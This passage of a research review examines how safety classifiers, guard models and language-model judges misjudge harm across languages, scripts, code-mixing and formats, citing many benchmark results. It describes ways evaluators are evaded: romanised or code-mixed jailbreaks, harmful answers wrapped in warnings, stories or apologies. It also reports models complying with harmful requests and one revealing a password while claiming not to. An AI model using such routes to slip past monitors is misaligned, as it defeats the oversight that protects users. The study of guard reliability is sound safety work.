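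F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. If all of it is, precision is always 100%, and F1 makes a classifier that misses a lot look better than it is. The older NVIDIA guard caught 27.9% of the harmful Arabic requests in Aya Red-teaming, but its F1 on them was 43.6%.

Lenin and colleagues publish both error rates of the multilingual HaloGuard for answers in PolyGuardPrompts. The last column below shows how HaloGuard would affect a measured harm rate, calculated from those error rates and the benchmark's true harm rate of 16.6%.

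| Language of the answers | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 20.4% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 22.9% |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 23.6% |

HaloGuard misses nearly five times as many harmful answers in Hindi as in English, but the harm rate it measures is higher in Hindi. Only a sixth of the answers are harmful, so the extra false alarms in Hindi outnumber the extra misses. With the same error rates, the measured rate would be lower in Hindi if more than about 32% of the answers were harmful. If half were harmful, as can happen in a jailbreak test, the measured rate would be about 50% in English and 45% in Hindi. Switching from English to Hindi could therefore make a model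 look more harmful on ordinary requests but less harmful in jailbreak tests.

These miss rates are probably lower than they would be on other text, because the developers wrote corrective training examples based on the classifier's failures on this same benchmark. The classifier missed an average of 31.7% of the harmful answers across the 17 languages before that step and 7.5% afterward.

HaloGuard is weak in Hindi despite having Hindi in its training data, but PolyGuard does almost as well in Hindi as in English. In tests by Joshi and colleagues on the same benchmark, PolyGuard had an F1 of 74.9 on Hindi answers and 77.7 on English ones. HaloGuard's underlying model may be worse at Hindi because it has only 0.8 billion parameters, compared with PolyGuard's 7 billion. Granite Guardian 3.1 is weak in Thai, with an F1 of 46.1, compared with 74.3 in English. A developer therefore needs error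 rates for the classifier in use and cannot rely on a general list of hard languages.

### When only part of the conversation changes language

PolyGuardPrompts translates whole conversations, so the request and the answer are always in the same language. None of the scores above measure how classifiers handle conversations that mix languages, such as an English request with a Hindi answer.

The mixture of languages could matter because a classifier of answers usually also receives the request, and may depend heavily on it. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their English classifier on 332 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless answer to the same request. It labelled both answers correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. In most of the others it flagged both or neither, which suggests that its labels depended mainly on the request. The language of the request would matter more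 to such a classifier than the language of the answer.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of the request's language on agent guards, which are models that decide whether each action is safe before an AI agent takes it. They took 1,220 labelled actions and translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The action, the agent's earlier steps and the correct label stayed the same, so any change in a guard's verdict had to come from the translation or from chance. To estimate the effect of chance, they also ran the English requests with trivial changes in spacing.

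The largest effect was on ShieldAgent, a specialised guard, which changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. The spacing changes altered only 1.6%. Across the 19 guards, the errors moved in both directions:

| Guard | Language of the request | Main effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Amharic | Caught 7.4 fewer unsafe actions per 100 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Amharic | Blocked 5.0 more safe actions per 100 |
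| ShieldAgent 7B | Swahili | Blocked 5.3 fewer safe actions per 100 |

ShieldAgent blocked 44% of safe actions in English, so its many changed verdicts were mostly an improvement. Recall fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Rewording the requests in English had less effect than translating them, which is evidence that the language itself affected the guards' verdicts.

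The changes were also concentrated in a few requests. For one request for a hotel recommendation in Paris, the guard TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's actions when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. An average over a whole test set can hide a failure like this.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two most accurate guards, showed no significant change in either error rate. Gemini gave exactly the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, apparently because the agent's earlier steps contained all the information Gemini needed. Its stability here is therefore not evidence that it understands requests equally well in every language.

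For several guards, including TS-Guard, verdicts changed more often when the agent's notes repeated the request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that these guards react to a mismatch between the notes and the request. If so, a foreign-language answer to an English request could change a verdict for the same reason. But other guards showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on automated checks for the translations into those languages.

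### Have multilingual guards closed the gap?

There is a good case that safety classifiers no longer miss much more harmful text in other widely used languages than in English. Qwen3Guard's scores on answers are almost the same across languages, and a classifier does not seem to need training data in every language it will be used on. When Joshi and colleagues trained a guard on English and Hindi, its average F1 on PolyGuardPrompts answers in 17 languages was 68.1. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 73.3, and adding up to eight more languages did not raise it further.

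The number of languages a guard supports can be misleading. Qwen3Guard's developers list 119 supported languages, but Chinese and English make up 49% of its training data, and 13 named languages make up 94%. None of the 13 is from sub-Saharan Africa. Its coverage of other languages depends on what the underlying model learned before its safety training.

Qwen3Guard 8B is less accurate outside English on RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic requests in 38 languages. The classifier has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. If "controversial" counts as harmful, its F1 is 92.1 in English and averages 83.9 in 30 less widely used languages. If "controversial" counts as safe, the scores are 74.8 and 43.9. The gap is wider in the second case because the classifier more often labels harmful requests "controversial" in the less widely used languages.

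Translation raises a larger doubt about these scores. Qwen3Guard's developers made its multilingual training data by machine-translating existing examples into 15 more languages. PolyGuardPrompts, the test on which it scores so well, also consists largely of translations from an English dataset. A high score therefore shows that a guard can detect translated versions of the harmful text found in English data, which is easier than detecting whatever harmful text a model might write in Arabic.

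To make their data less English, Joshi and colleagues had a language model adapt culturally specific examples before translating them. For an Indian setting, for instance, the model changed a request for jokes about Jews into one for jokes about Sikhs. Adapting the data raised the average F1 across eight tests by about one point. But they adapted the examples in English and kept the original categories of harm, and some of the adaptations were superficial or changed nothing.

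Their quality filter may also have removed some of the hardest cases. It translated each example back into English, ran an English guard on it, and discarded the example if the label had changed. The aim was to remove faulty translations. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on a guard model from Ant Group, warns that translation can weaken harmful intent or change the correct label, and describes a similar check. However, such a filter also discards any text whose harm is clear in Thai but not in its English translation. A guard that learns from the remaining examples is trained mostly on harm that an English guard can already detect.

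Translated tests also carry over mistakes in the original labels. Vajjala found harmless questions labelled harmful in MultiJail, such as "What are the duties of a good wife?" A classifier that correctly lets this question through is scored as missing harm in all ten of the benchmark's languages. This inflates miss rates without necessarily creating a gap between languages. Tests that contain only harmful requests can also make a classifier look better than it is, because one that flags nearly everything in a language will seem to have excellent recall there. On RTP-LX, which also includes harmless requests, the Granite Guardian models tended to flag too much, especially in Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

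The strongest evidence that a gap remains comes from tests written or checked by native speakers. Sabadin and colleagues tested safety classifiers on hateful sentences that contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and the table shows the share of these sentences that each classifier missed.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 15.0% | 19.3% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
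| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8.6% | 9.3% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 4.3% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard 8B scored almost the same in Arabic as in English on translated answers, but it missed seven times as many of these hateful sentences in Arabic. It did better than the smaller Qwen3Guard in English and Spanish but not in Arabic, so the gap between languages was wider for the larger model. Individual native speakers could usually tell the hateful Arabic sentences from similar harmless ones, with an average accuracy of 86%. The Hindi figures partly reflect the unusual script. PolyGuard had lower miss rates, but it also flagged between 57% and 69% of the harmless sentences in every language.

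This test is a limited guide to harm rates. The guards judged each sentence as a user's request, and their developers did not design them to moderate hate speech. The test included only about 140 implicitly hateful sentences per language, written from about 20 templates. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops harm-detection systems and would benefit if the field adopted their approach.

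NVIDIA's multilingual guard caught 93.7% of the Arabic requests in Aya Red-teaming, which were also written separately in each language, so writing requests this way does not alone explain the failures. The Aya requests may have been easier to catch because they were more explicit. If so, multilingual guards detect explicit requests for harmful content in major languages almost as well as in English, but still do worse outside English when the harm is implied. An evaluator would then undercount subtle harm, such as veiled hatred or manipulation, more than instructions for a crime.

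There is much less evidence for most African languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages labelled by native speakers, on which accuracy depended heavily on the language. Neither PolyGuardPrompts nor NVIDIA's test set includes a language from sub-Saharan Africa, so a good score on them doesn't justify trusting a low harm rate in Swahili or Yoruba.

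## Do language-model judges score harm reliably across languages?

Language-model judges are not yet reliable enough to score harm in every language without human checks. In a joint test by government AI institutes, a judge missed more than half of the unacceptable answers to a set of Japanese requests and wrongly flagged none, so it made the models look safer than they were. Some other judges flag too many answers. Most research on judges across languages measures their consistency or their accuracy on harmless tasks, and neither shows whether a judge will overstate or understate the rate of harm.

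### The joint test by government institutes

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Some of the prompts were harmless.

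A third model, which the institutes did not name, judged whether each answer was acceptable or unacceptable, and whether it was a refusal. "Unacceptable" roughly means that the answer enables or encourages the harm in question, or that the jailbreak succeeds. Human annotators then labelled the same answers, and disagreed with the judge on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages.

| Language of the request | Disagreement | Direction of the judge's errors |
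|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Missed harm, where counts exist |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Missed harm in the one published example |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Missed some borderline leaks of private details |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Mostly missed unsafe details |
| French | 8.3% | Mainly disagreed about refusals |
| Korean | 6.7% | Not stated |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites the high disagreement rates in Japanese and Telugu as a warning about automated judges. Those two rates alone do not show whether the judges overstate or understate harm.

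The Japanese institute published counts that settle the question for 400 of its requests:

| Model | Unacceptable, according to annotators | Of these, caught by the judge | Harm rate, annotators | Harm rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Second model | 30 | 11 | 7.5% | 2.8% |

Across the two models, the judge flagged 47% of the answers that the annotators found unacceptable and none of the 689 they found acceptable. It therefore understated the harm rate by half for one model and by almost two thirds for the other. The lack of false positives may partly be because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and may have hesitated to overrule it when it called an answer unacceptable. They could also have deferred to it when it wrongly accepted an answer, which would have hidden some of its misses.

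Much of the disagreement in Japanese was about refusals. The judge missed 159 of the 376 answers that the annotators counted as refusals. Such errors don't change the harm rate, but they make it harder to tell a refusal from a failed answer. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. In Kiswahili (Swahili), it labelled many more answers as refusals than the annotators did. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, so the 8.3% in the table is weak evidence about harm.

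The judge sometimes flagged harmless answers too. In Kiswahili, it marked several safe answers as unacceptable, including an off-topic reply to someone asking what to do about a hacked tax account. It also rejected a Farsi story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition because it judged that the story endorsed illegal weapons. It accepted a similar story in English, in which the hero had a Western name instead of an Afghan one. The institutes gave no counts for these errors.

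### Why the judge missed harm

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. One request was for instructions on running advertisements with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused it in English. In Telugu, one of them gave step-by-step instructions with a short section on ethics at the end, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section.

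The judge also missed subtler problems. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms, a model's English answer advised avoiding contact and reporting the activity. Its Farsi answer gave mostly similar advice but suggested talking to the neighbour directly, and the judge did not flag this suggestion. In Cantonese, the judge accepted answers that encouraged something malicious as long as they contained no detailed steps. In French, a model revealed a password while saying that it could not reveal it, and the judge scored the answer as keeping the password secret.

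The disagreement rates group answers by the language of the request, but the models often answered in another language. The rates therefore don't show that the judge reads Japanese and Telugu badly. In the Telugu example, the answer that the judge scored wrongly was entirely in English.

Annotators saw mixed-language output for every request language except English and French. One model answered more than 75% of Telugu requests in English, and one answered 35% of Farsi requests in English. For the set of Japanese requests with published counts, 62% of the outputs were in English. For Cantonese requests, one model wrote 50% of its answers entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, while the other wrote 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. Some answers to Malay requests switched to Indonesian, English or Japanese.

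A high disagreement rate in a language could therefore mean that the judge understands text in that language less well, or that the models respond to requests in that language with more of the half-compliant answers that mislead a judge in any language. The second explanation has some support, because answers that began with a warning also caused much of the disagreement in English. Separating the two would require disagreement rates broken down by the language of the answer, which the institutes did not publish.

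Some separate evidence suggests that the language of the answer matters. Nawal and colleagues found that where translating Igbo and Swahili answers into English shifted their judge's verdicts in one direction, the shift was towards "harmful".

### Limits of the joint test

The institutes ran most of the tests once and had few annotators. Only one person labelled the answers in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Four people reviewed Korean answers, and they often disagreed. Reviewers sometimes changed their own labels on a second reading, occasionally after looking at the judge's output. Some disagreements with the judge are therefore about borderline answers that people also disagree on.

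The tests also differed between languages. Jailbreaking produced the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested it, but the Cantonese and Farsi sets contained no jailbreak requests. This may be why disagreement in Cantonese stayed at or below 5%. Translation also changed the meaning of at least one request. The English version asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy".

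The earlier tests took place in the months before February 2025, and newer judges may do better. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 779 requests that people had written in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and on models' answers to those requests. Professional annotators had labelled both the requests and the answers. The best judge in one language was not the best in another, and a model's general knowledge in a language did not predict how well it judged safety there. A developer therefore cannot choose a judge from its scores on ordinary multilingual tests.

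About half of these requests depended on local knowledge, such as slang. Explaining the local terms to the judges did not consistently improve accuracy, probably because most of the judges already understood them. In these four widely used languages, the remaining errors therefore seem to come less from misunderstanding the text than from differing with the annotators on what counts as unsafe.

### Do judges favour English?

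A judge could also distort a comparison by preferring answers in one language regardless of their content. Researchers have mostly looked for this in pairwise judging, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions with one right and one wrong answer. One answer was in English and the other was in one of 14 other languages. A judge with no language preference should be equally accurate whichever answer is in English. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was too, so they favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, but M-Prometheus 14B, which its developers trained for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the other language.

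When the two answers were in different languages, the language of the answers affected accuracy more than the language of the question did. Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern when both answers were in the same language, but their published formulas for the two effects appear to be swapped in that part of the study, so the mixed-language result is safer to rely on. They also checked whether judges prefer text that is more predictable to them. Predictability explained some of the preference for English, but judges still favoured English when two answers were equally predictable.

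*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no preference for English over Chinese. Its protocol, Judge-LS, showed four judges a good English answer next to its Chinese translation and allowed them to call a tie. The judges called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose the Chinese version 15.0% of the time and the English version 2.6%. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because Yin's judges compared equivalent answers, while Zhou and colleagues' judges had to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A judge may favor English mainly when it is uncertain which answer is right.

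Judge-LS found that judges were less accurate outside English. Yin took 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction better, and translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the version. More changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Faulty translations could explain some of this, but removing the 19 most suspicious items made little difference.

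These preferences are only indirectly relevant to harm rates, because harm evaluators usually score one answer at a time. If a judge scores how useful an answer would be to a criminal, a bias towards English could make an English answer seem more harmful than the same answer in Swahili, but neither study tested this.

### How consistent are judges?

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models score the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task and 25 overall. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the verdicts in all languages agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce:

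κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was about 0.3, but kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely differ. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. When a judge accepts that many answers, its verdicts in two languages would agree 95.4% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to an observed agreement of about 96%. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, yet its verdicts differed between languages more often. It accepted only 65.6% of the summaries, so by the same calculation its verdicts agreed about 79% of the time.

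Kappa is therefore a poor guide to how far a harm rate would shift. *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of safety in South Asian languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 between its judge and bilingual reviewers, and the same limitation applies to that figure.

Fu and Liu's comparison between languages is more informative. Judges' verdicts matched their English verdicts better in European languages such as German and Spanish than in low-resource ones such as Telugu. Neither larger models nor multilingual training clearly helped. But the evidence on training comes from comparing one multilingual model with four others that differ from it in many ways. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests the effect of training more directly by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on different data. When the model was trained only in English, its scores correlated with the reference scores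 at 0.84 in English and 0.59 in Basque. Training in several languages raised the Basque correlation to 0.76 and lowered the English one only to 0.80.

Swahili seems to be especially hard for small judges. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged good answers in controlled ways, such as cutting sentences or changing numbers, and asked a compressed 7-billion-parameter model to pick the better version. The model was right 82% of the time in English, 84% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two versions, the model gave the same verdict for 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili ones.

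A reliability score that combines accuracy with penalties for such biases was 0.714 in Hindi and 0.550 in Swahili, a gap of 16 points, although the paper gives it as 23. The test used one weak judge and ten original answers per language, so it is stronger evidence that small judges need checking than that they are worse in Swahili by this amount. It also shows that verdicts can be unstable in English alone. Studies that count changed verdicts between languages also need to measure instability within a single language, or they will attribute it to the change of language.

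### Does the language of the written policy matter?

Alloula and colleagues found that judges follow their written policy only loosely. When the researchers changed the policy, for example to treat all information about self-harm as acceptable, the judges' assessments of what is unsafe mostly stayed the same. One might therefore expect the language the policy is written in to make little difference.

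Language makes a large difference to some judges' scores. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test published by Mozilla.ai, used 30 questions that might come up in asylum cases, such as how to receive money from Iran under sanctions. Three models answered each question in English and in Farsi, giving 180 answers. Three evaluators scored every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi. A Farsi speaker on the research team also scored the answers.

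Glider, which scores answers on a five-point scale, changed its score by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answers. GPT-5-nano, which answered yes or no, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge, which also uses a five-point scale, changed its score by two or more points in at most 3.3% of cases.

Glider was stricter than the human annotator under both policies, and usually stricter still under the Farsi one. If low scores count as harm, it over-reports harm, and more so with a Farsi policy. GPT-5-nano also over-reported, but the effect of the policy's language depended on the language of the answers:

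| Answers | Flagged by the annotator | Flagged by GPT-5-nano, English policy | Flagged by GPT-5-nano, Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in English | 2 | 18 | 7 |
| 90 in Farsi | 5 | 11 | 13 |

GPT-5-nano flagged more of the English answers when the policy was written in English, and more of the Farsi answers when the policy was written in Farsi. A developer who changed only the language of the policy would reach the opposite conclusion about which language was riskier. The annotator found slightly more violations in Farsi.

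FlowJudge was the most consistent of the three evaluators, and its scores barely changed with the policy's language, but it was too lenient, especially towards Farsi answers. The annotator gave Mistral Small's answers an average of 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. FlowJudge, averaged over the two policies, gave them 4.53 and 4.74. It also scored GPT-4o's answers higher in Farsi than in English, reversing the annotator's order for both models and hiding the weaker safety of the Farsi answers.

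The test is small and relies on one annotator. Its policy covers practicality, accuracy and tone as well as safety, so a low score often means the advice was unhelpful, not harmful. Some of GPT-5-nano's verdicts may also have changed between the two policies by chance, since the researchers published no comparison of repeated runs under the same policy.

### How often do researchers check their judges?

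Researchers can learn which way a judge errs by comparing a sample of its verdicts with human labels in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed how often researchers make this comparison. A keyword search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, returned 650 papers on language-model judges. Only 49 mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings in the title or abstract, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate output.

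Of these 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but not always one where the check was most needed. One paper built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers did not check the judge at all, and three of those used it on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Nearly half of the 33 used judges from a single model family, so their results cannot show whether a judge from another family would disagree.

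The survey also cites earlier work on GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages. When people disagreed about a text's quality, GPT-4 tended to score it higher, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A harm judge with the same leniency would under-report harm in those languages, though leniency about quality may not extend to harm.

The papers on safety or toxicity, which matter most to this report's question, were the least likely to check their judge against human or other trusted labels. Only four of the 33 papers covered these topics, and three of those four made no such comparison.

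## Do changes of script and format mislead evaluators in the same way?

Changes of script and format can mislead an evaluator about as badly as a change of language, but the effect varies more between evaluators. When researchers wrote Bangla requests in Latin letters, two multilingual safety classifiers missed about twice as many unsafe requests, while a third missed slightly fewer. Mixing languages within a sentence barely affected the same classifiers. In English, retelling harmful answers as stories tripled one evaluator's miss rate and hardly changed another's. Most of the evidence on script and mixing concerns requests, so it applies only indirectly to harm rates.

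### How a classifier comes to depend on script

A classifier processes text as tokens. Strings that were common in the text used to build its vocabulary stay whole, and rarer ones break into fragments. A Bangla word written in Latin letters (romanised Bangla) therefore becomes a different sequence of tokens from the same word in Bangla script, often made of fragments that the model learned mainly from English. Romanised Bangla also has no standard spelling. The word for "good" may appear as "bhalo" or "valo", so the model is trained on fewer examples of each spelling.

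Script also affects how well safety training carries over between languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) grouped 100 languages by how similarly a multilingual model represents them, and trained a classifier on only 13. They found that the model tends to represent languages with similar scripts and spelling in similar ways, which helps the classifier handle languages it was not trained on. Romanised Bangla shares its words with Bangla but its script with English, so it may not benefit from this transfer.

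To test this, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, put 10,245 requests into three forms: Bangla script, romanised Bangla, and a code-mixed form in which English, Hindi or Urdu replaced about 40% of the words. They then trained the same small classifier on each form to sort requests into four levels of severity. The table shows its F1, averaged over the four levels.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on romanised | Tested on code-mixed |
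|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 39.4 | 76.3 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| Code-mixed | 81.2 | 42.9 | 85.9 |
| All three | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

The underlying model had seen pairs of native and romanised text in its general training, but what it learned about safety in one script still carried over poorly to the other. Training the classifier on all three forms removed most of the gap, so the weakness came from the safety data rather than a limit on what the classifier could learn.

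A classifier can also learn to treat a script as a sign of harm. An early version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier of requests and the predecessor of HaloGuard 2.0, learned to treat non-Latin script this way because its developers had translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. If a classifier of answers had this fault, a model that switched to Chinese would appear more harmful whatever it wrote.

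The developers then translated each harmful example together with a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that script no longer predicted the label. The table shows results for the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0.

| Language group | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
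| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The developers call the fix partial. They compare these false-positive rates with an English rate of 4.3% from other benchmarks, but the problem seems to have disappeared in Chinese when the comparison is with the English figure in the same table. It remains severe in the last two groups, which probably contain only Thai and Hindi, judging from the published average. The developers attribute this to a low share of harmful examples in those groups' training data, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

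### Romanised requests

Kabir and colleagues also ran three existing guards on 1,351 unsafe requests in each form. One of them, *IndicGuard* (2026), covers Indian languages and was trained on machine translations, which normally use native scripts. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each guard missed.

| Guard | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
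| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

General-purpose language models, the kind researchers use as judges, varied just as much when asked to classify the requests. Command A+ missed 49.2% in Bangla script and 87.8% in romanised form, while Gemma 4 31B's miss rate rose only from 47.4% to 49.1%.

Software produced the romanised requests and nobody checked them, so they may differ from what people type. The "unsafe" requests also include insults that ask for no harmful help, and some guards may not be meant to flag these. Most of the harmless requests were easily recognised customer complaints built from templates. The study is therefore better evidence about misses than about false positives.

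Unfamiliar spelling can cause false positives too. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) built a small guard for six written forms of Bangla. They found that its main remaining fault was blocking harmless requests written in dialect or with irregular spelling. The dialect requests came from a separate dataset, so something other than dialect may have caused some of these errors.

Their scoring also shows a problem with refusal-phrase matching. They searched for refusal phrases in English, Bangla and romanised Bangla, and by this measure attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 without the guard succeeded at least 93.8% of the time. In the tests by Kabir and colleagues, where language models judged the answers, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 23% to 30% of harmful requests, depending on the form. The requests differed, but such a wide gap suggests that the phrase list missed many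 safe answers. Phrase lists are especially unreliable for romanised Bangla, which has no standard spelling.

Romanising a request can also lower the measured attack success rate. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that the average rate fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in romanised text. But the tasks inside these attacks were harmless, and the models had to state in a fixed format whether they would comply. Malformed replies counted as abstentions, so part of the drop may come from models that failed to follow the format. The correlations with measures of romanisation and tokenisation were only about 0.3, which would account for roughly a tenth of the variation. An earlier study, *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024), describes GPT-4 giving unsafe answers to requests in romanised Arabic.

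### Code-mixed requests

The best-known code-mixing benchmarks test whether a mixed request changes what a model writes, not whether an evaluator can read mixed answers. For *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) made 315 harmful requests that each combined about eight languages. Compared with the English versions, the mixed requests raised the attack success rate from 13.7% to 26.0% for GPT-4o and from 20.5% to 46.7% for Qwen 1.5 7B. The models mostly answered in English, so the judge's ability to read other languages probably explains little of the rise, although more of the answers were confused. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) also reports increases in three small models, and the largest increase was from 37% to 69%.

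These benchmarks do not show that mixing languages always makes models less safe. In *Qorǵau*, Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) put 500 risky questions to four models in Kazakh, in Russian and in the mixture of the two that people often speak in Kazakhstan. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o, as judge, labelled unsafe.

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 6.8% | 17.2% |
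| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 1.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| YandexGPT | 13.0% | 8.4% | 7.2% |

Only Llama was clearly worst on mixed requests. The judge agreed with people on about 90% of sampled Kazakh and Russian answers, but the researchers reported no similar check for mixed requests. Differences of one or two percentage points could therefore easily come from the judge's errors.

In *Going PLACES* (2026), people in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote prompts for image generators, often mixing English with local languages. The researchers ran two filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, on the mixed prompts and on their English translations.

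| Filter | Flagged only in English | Flagged only when mixed | All flagged, English → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.1% | 1.6% | 5.5% → 4.9% |
| Perspective API | 5.3% | 5.0% | 20.9% → 20.6% |

The study stresses that when prompts mixed languages, ShieldGemma passed 39% of those it had flagged in English. It passed a prompt about serving raw pork in a "masjid" but flagged the same prompt with "mosque". Yet almost as many verdicts changed in the other direction. ShieldGemma flagged a prompt for a picture of a man holding "igiya", but not the same prompt with "rope". The overall rate of flagged prompts therefore barely changed, although many individual verdicts were unreliable.

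Code-mixing also had little effect on the guards that Kabir and colleagues tested, raising their miss rates by two or three percentage points. For the general-purpose models, the number of words replaced made little difference. Mixing may be a bigger problem when the text is also romanised. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), most models scored below 50% at detecting toxicity in romanised Indian-language text mixed with English.

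### Style and layout in English

A change of format can also mislead evaluators, even when the language and script stay the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless English answers as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows the share of harmful answers that evaluators missed and the measured harm rates, which are calculated from the published error rates. The true harm rate was always 50%.

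| Evaluator | Original | Bullet points | News | Story | Measured harm rate, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 54% → 58% |

If training gave a model a more narrative style, three of these evaluators would rate it as safer than before and Llama Guard 3 would rate it as slightly more harmful. Bullet points barely changed how many harmful answers the evaluators missed. The test had only 50 harmful answers, so each counts for two percentage points and small differences mean little, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more answers when they were written as stories.

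Text added to mislead an evaluator can cause far more errors, and in one such test WildGuard missed every harmful answer. An evaluator can also miss harmful answers that were deliberately encoded if it cannot decode them.

An apology can make a harmful answer look safer to a language-model judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The right verdict was a tie. Nine judges preferred the copy with the apology, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points, and GPT-4 Turbo had the largest margin. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points.

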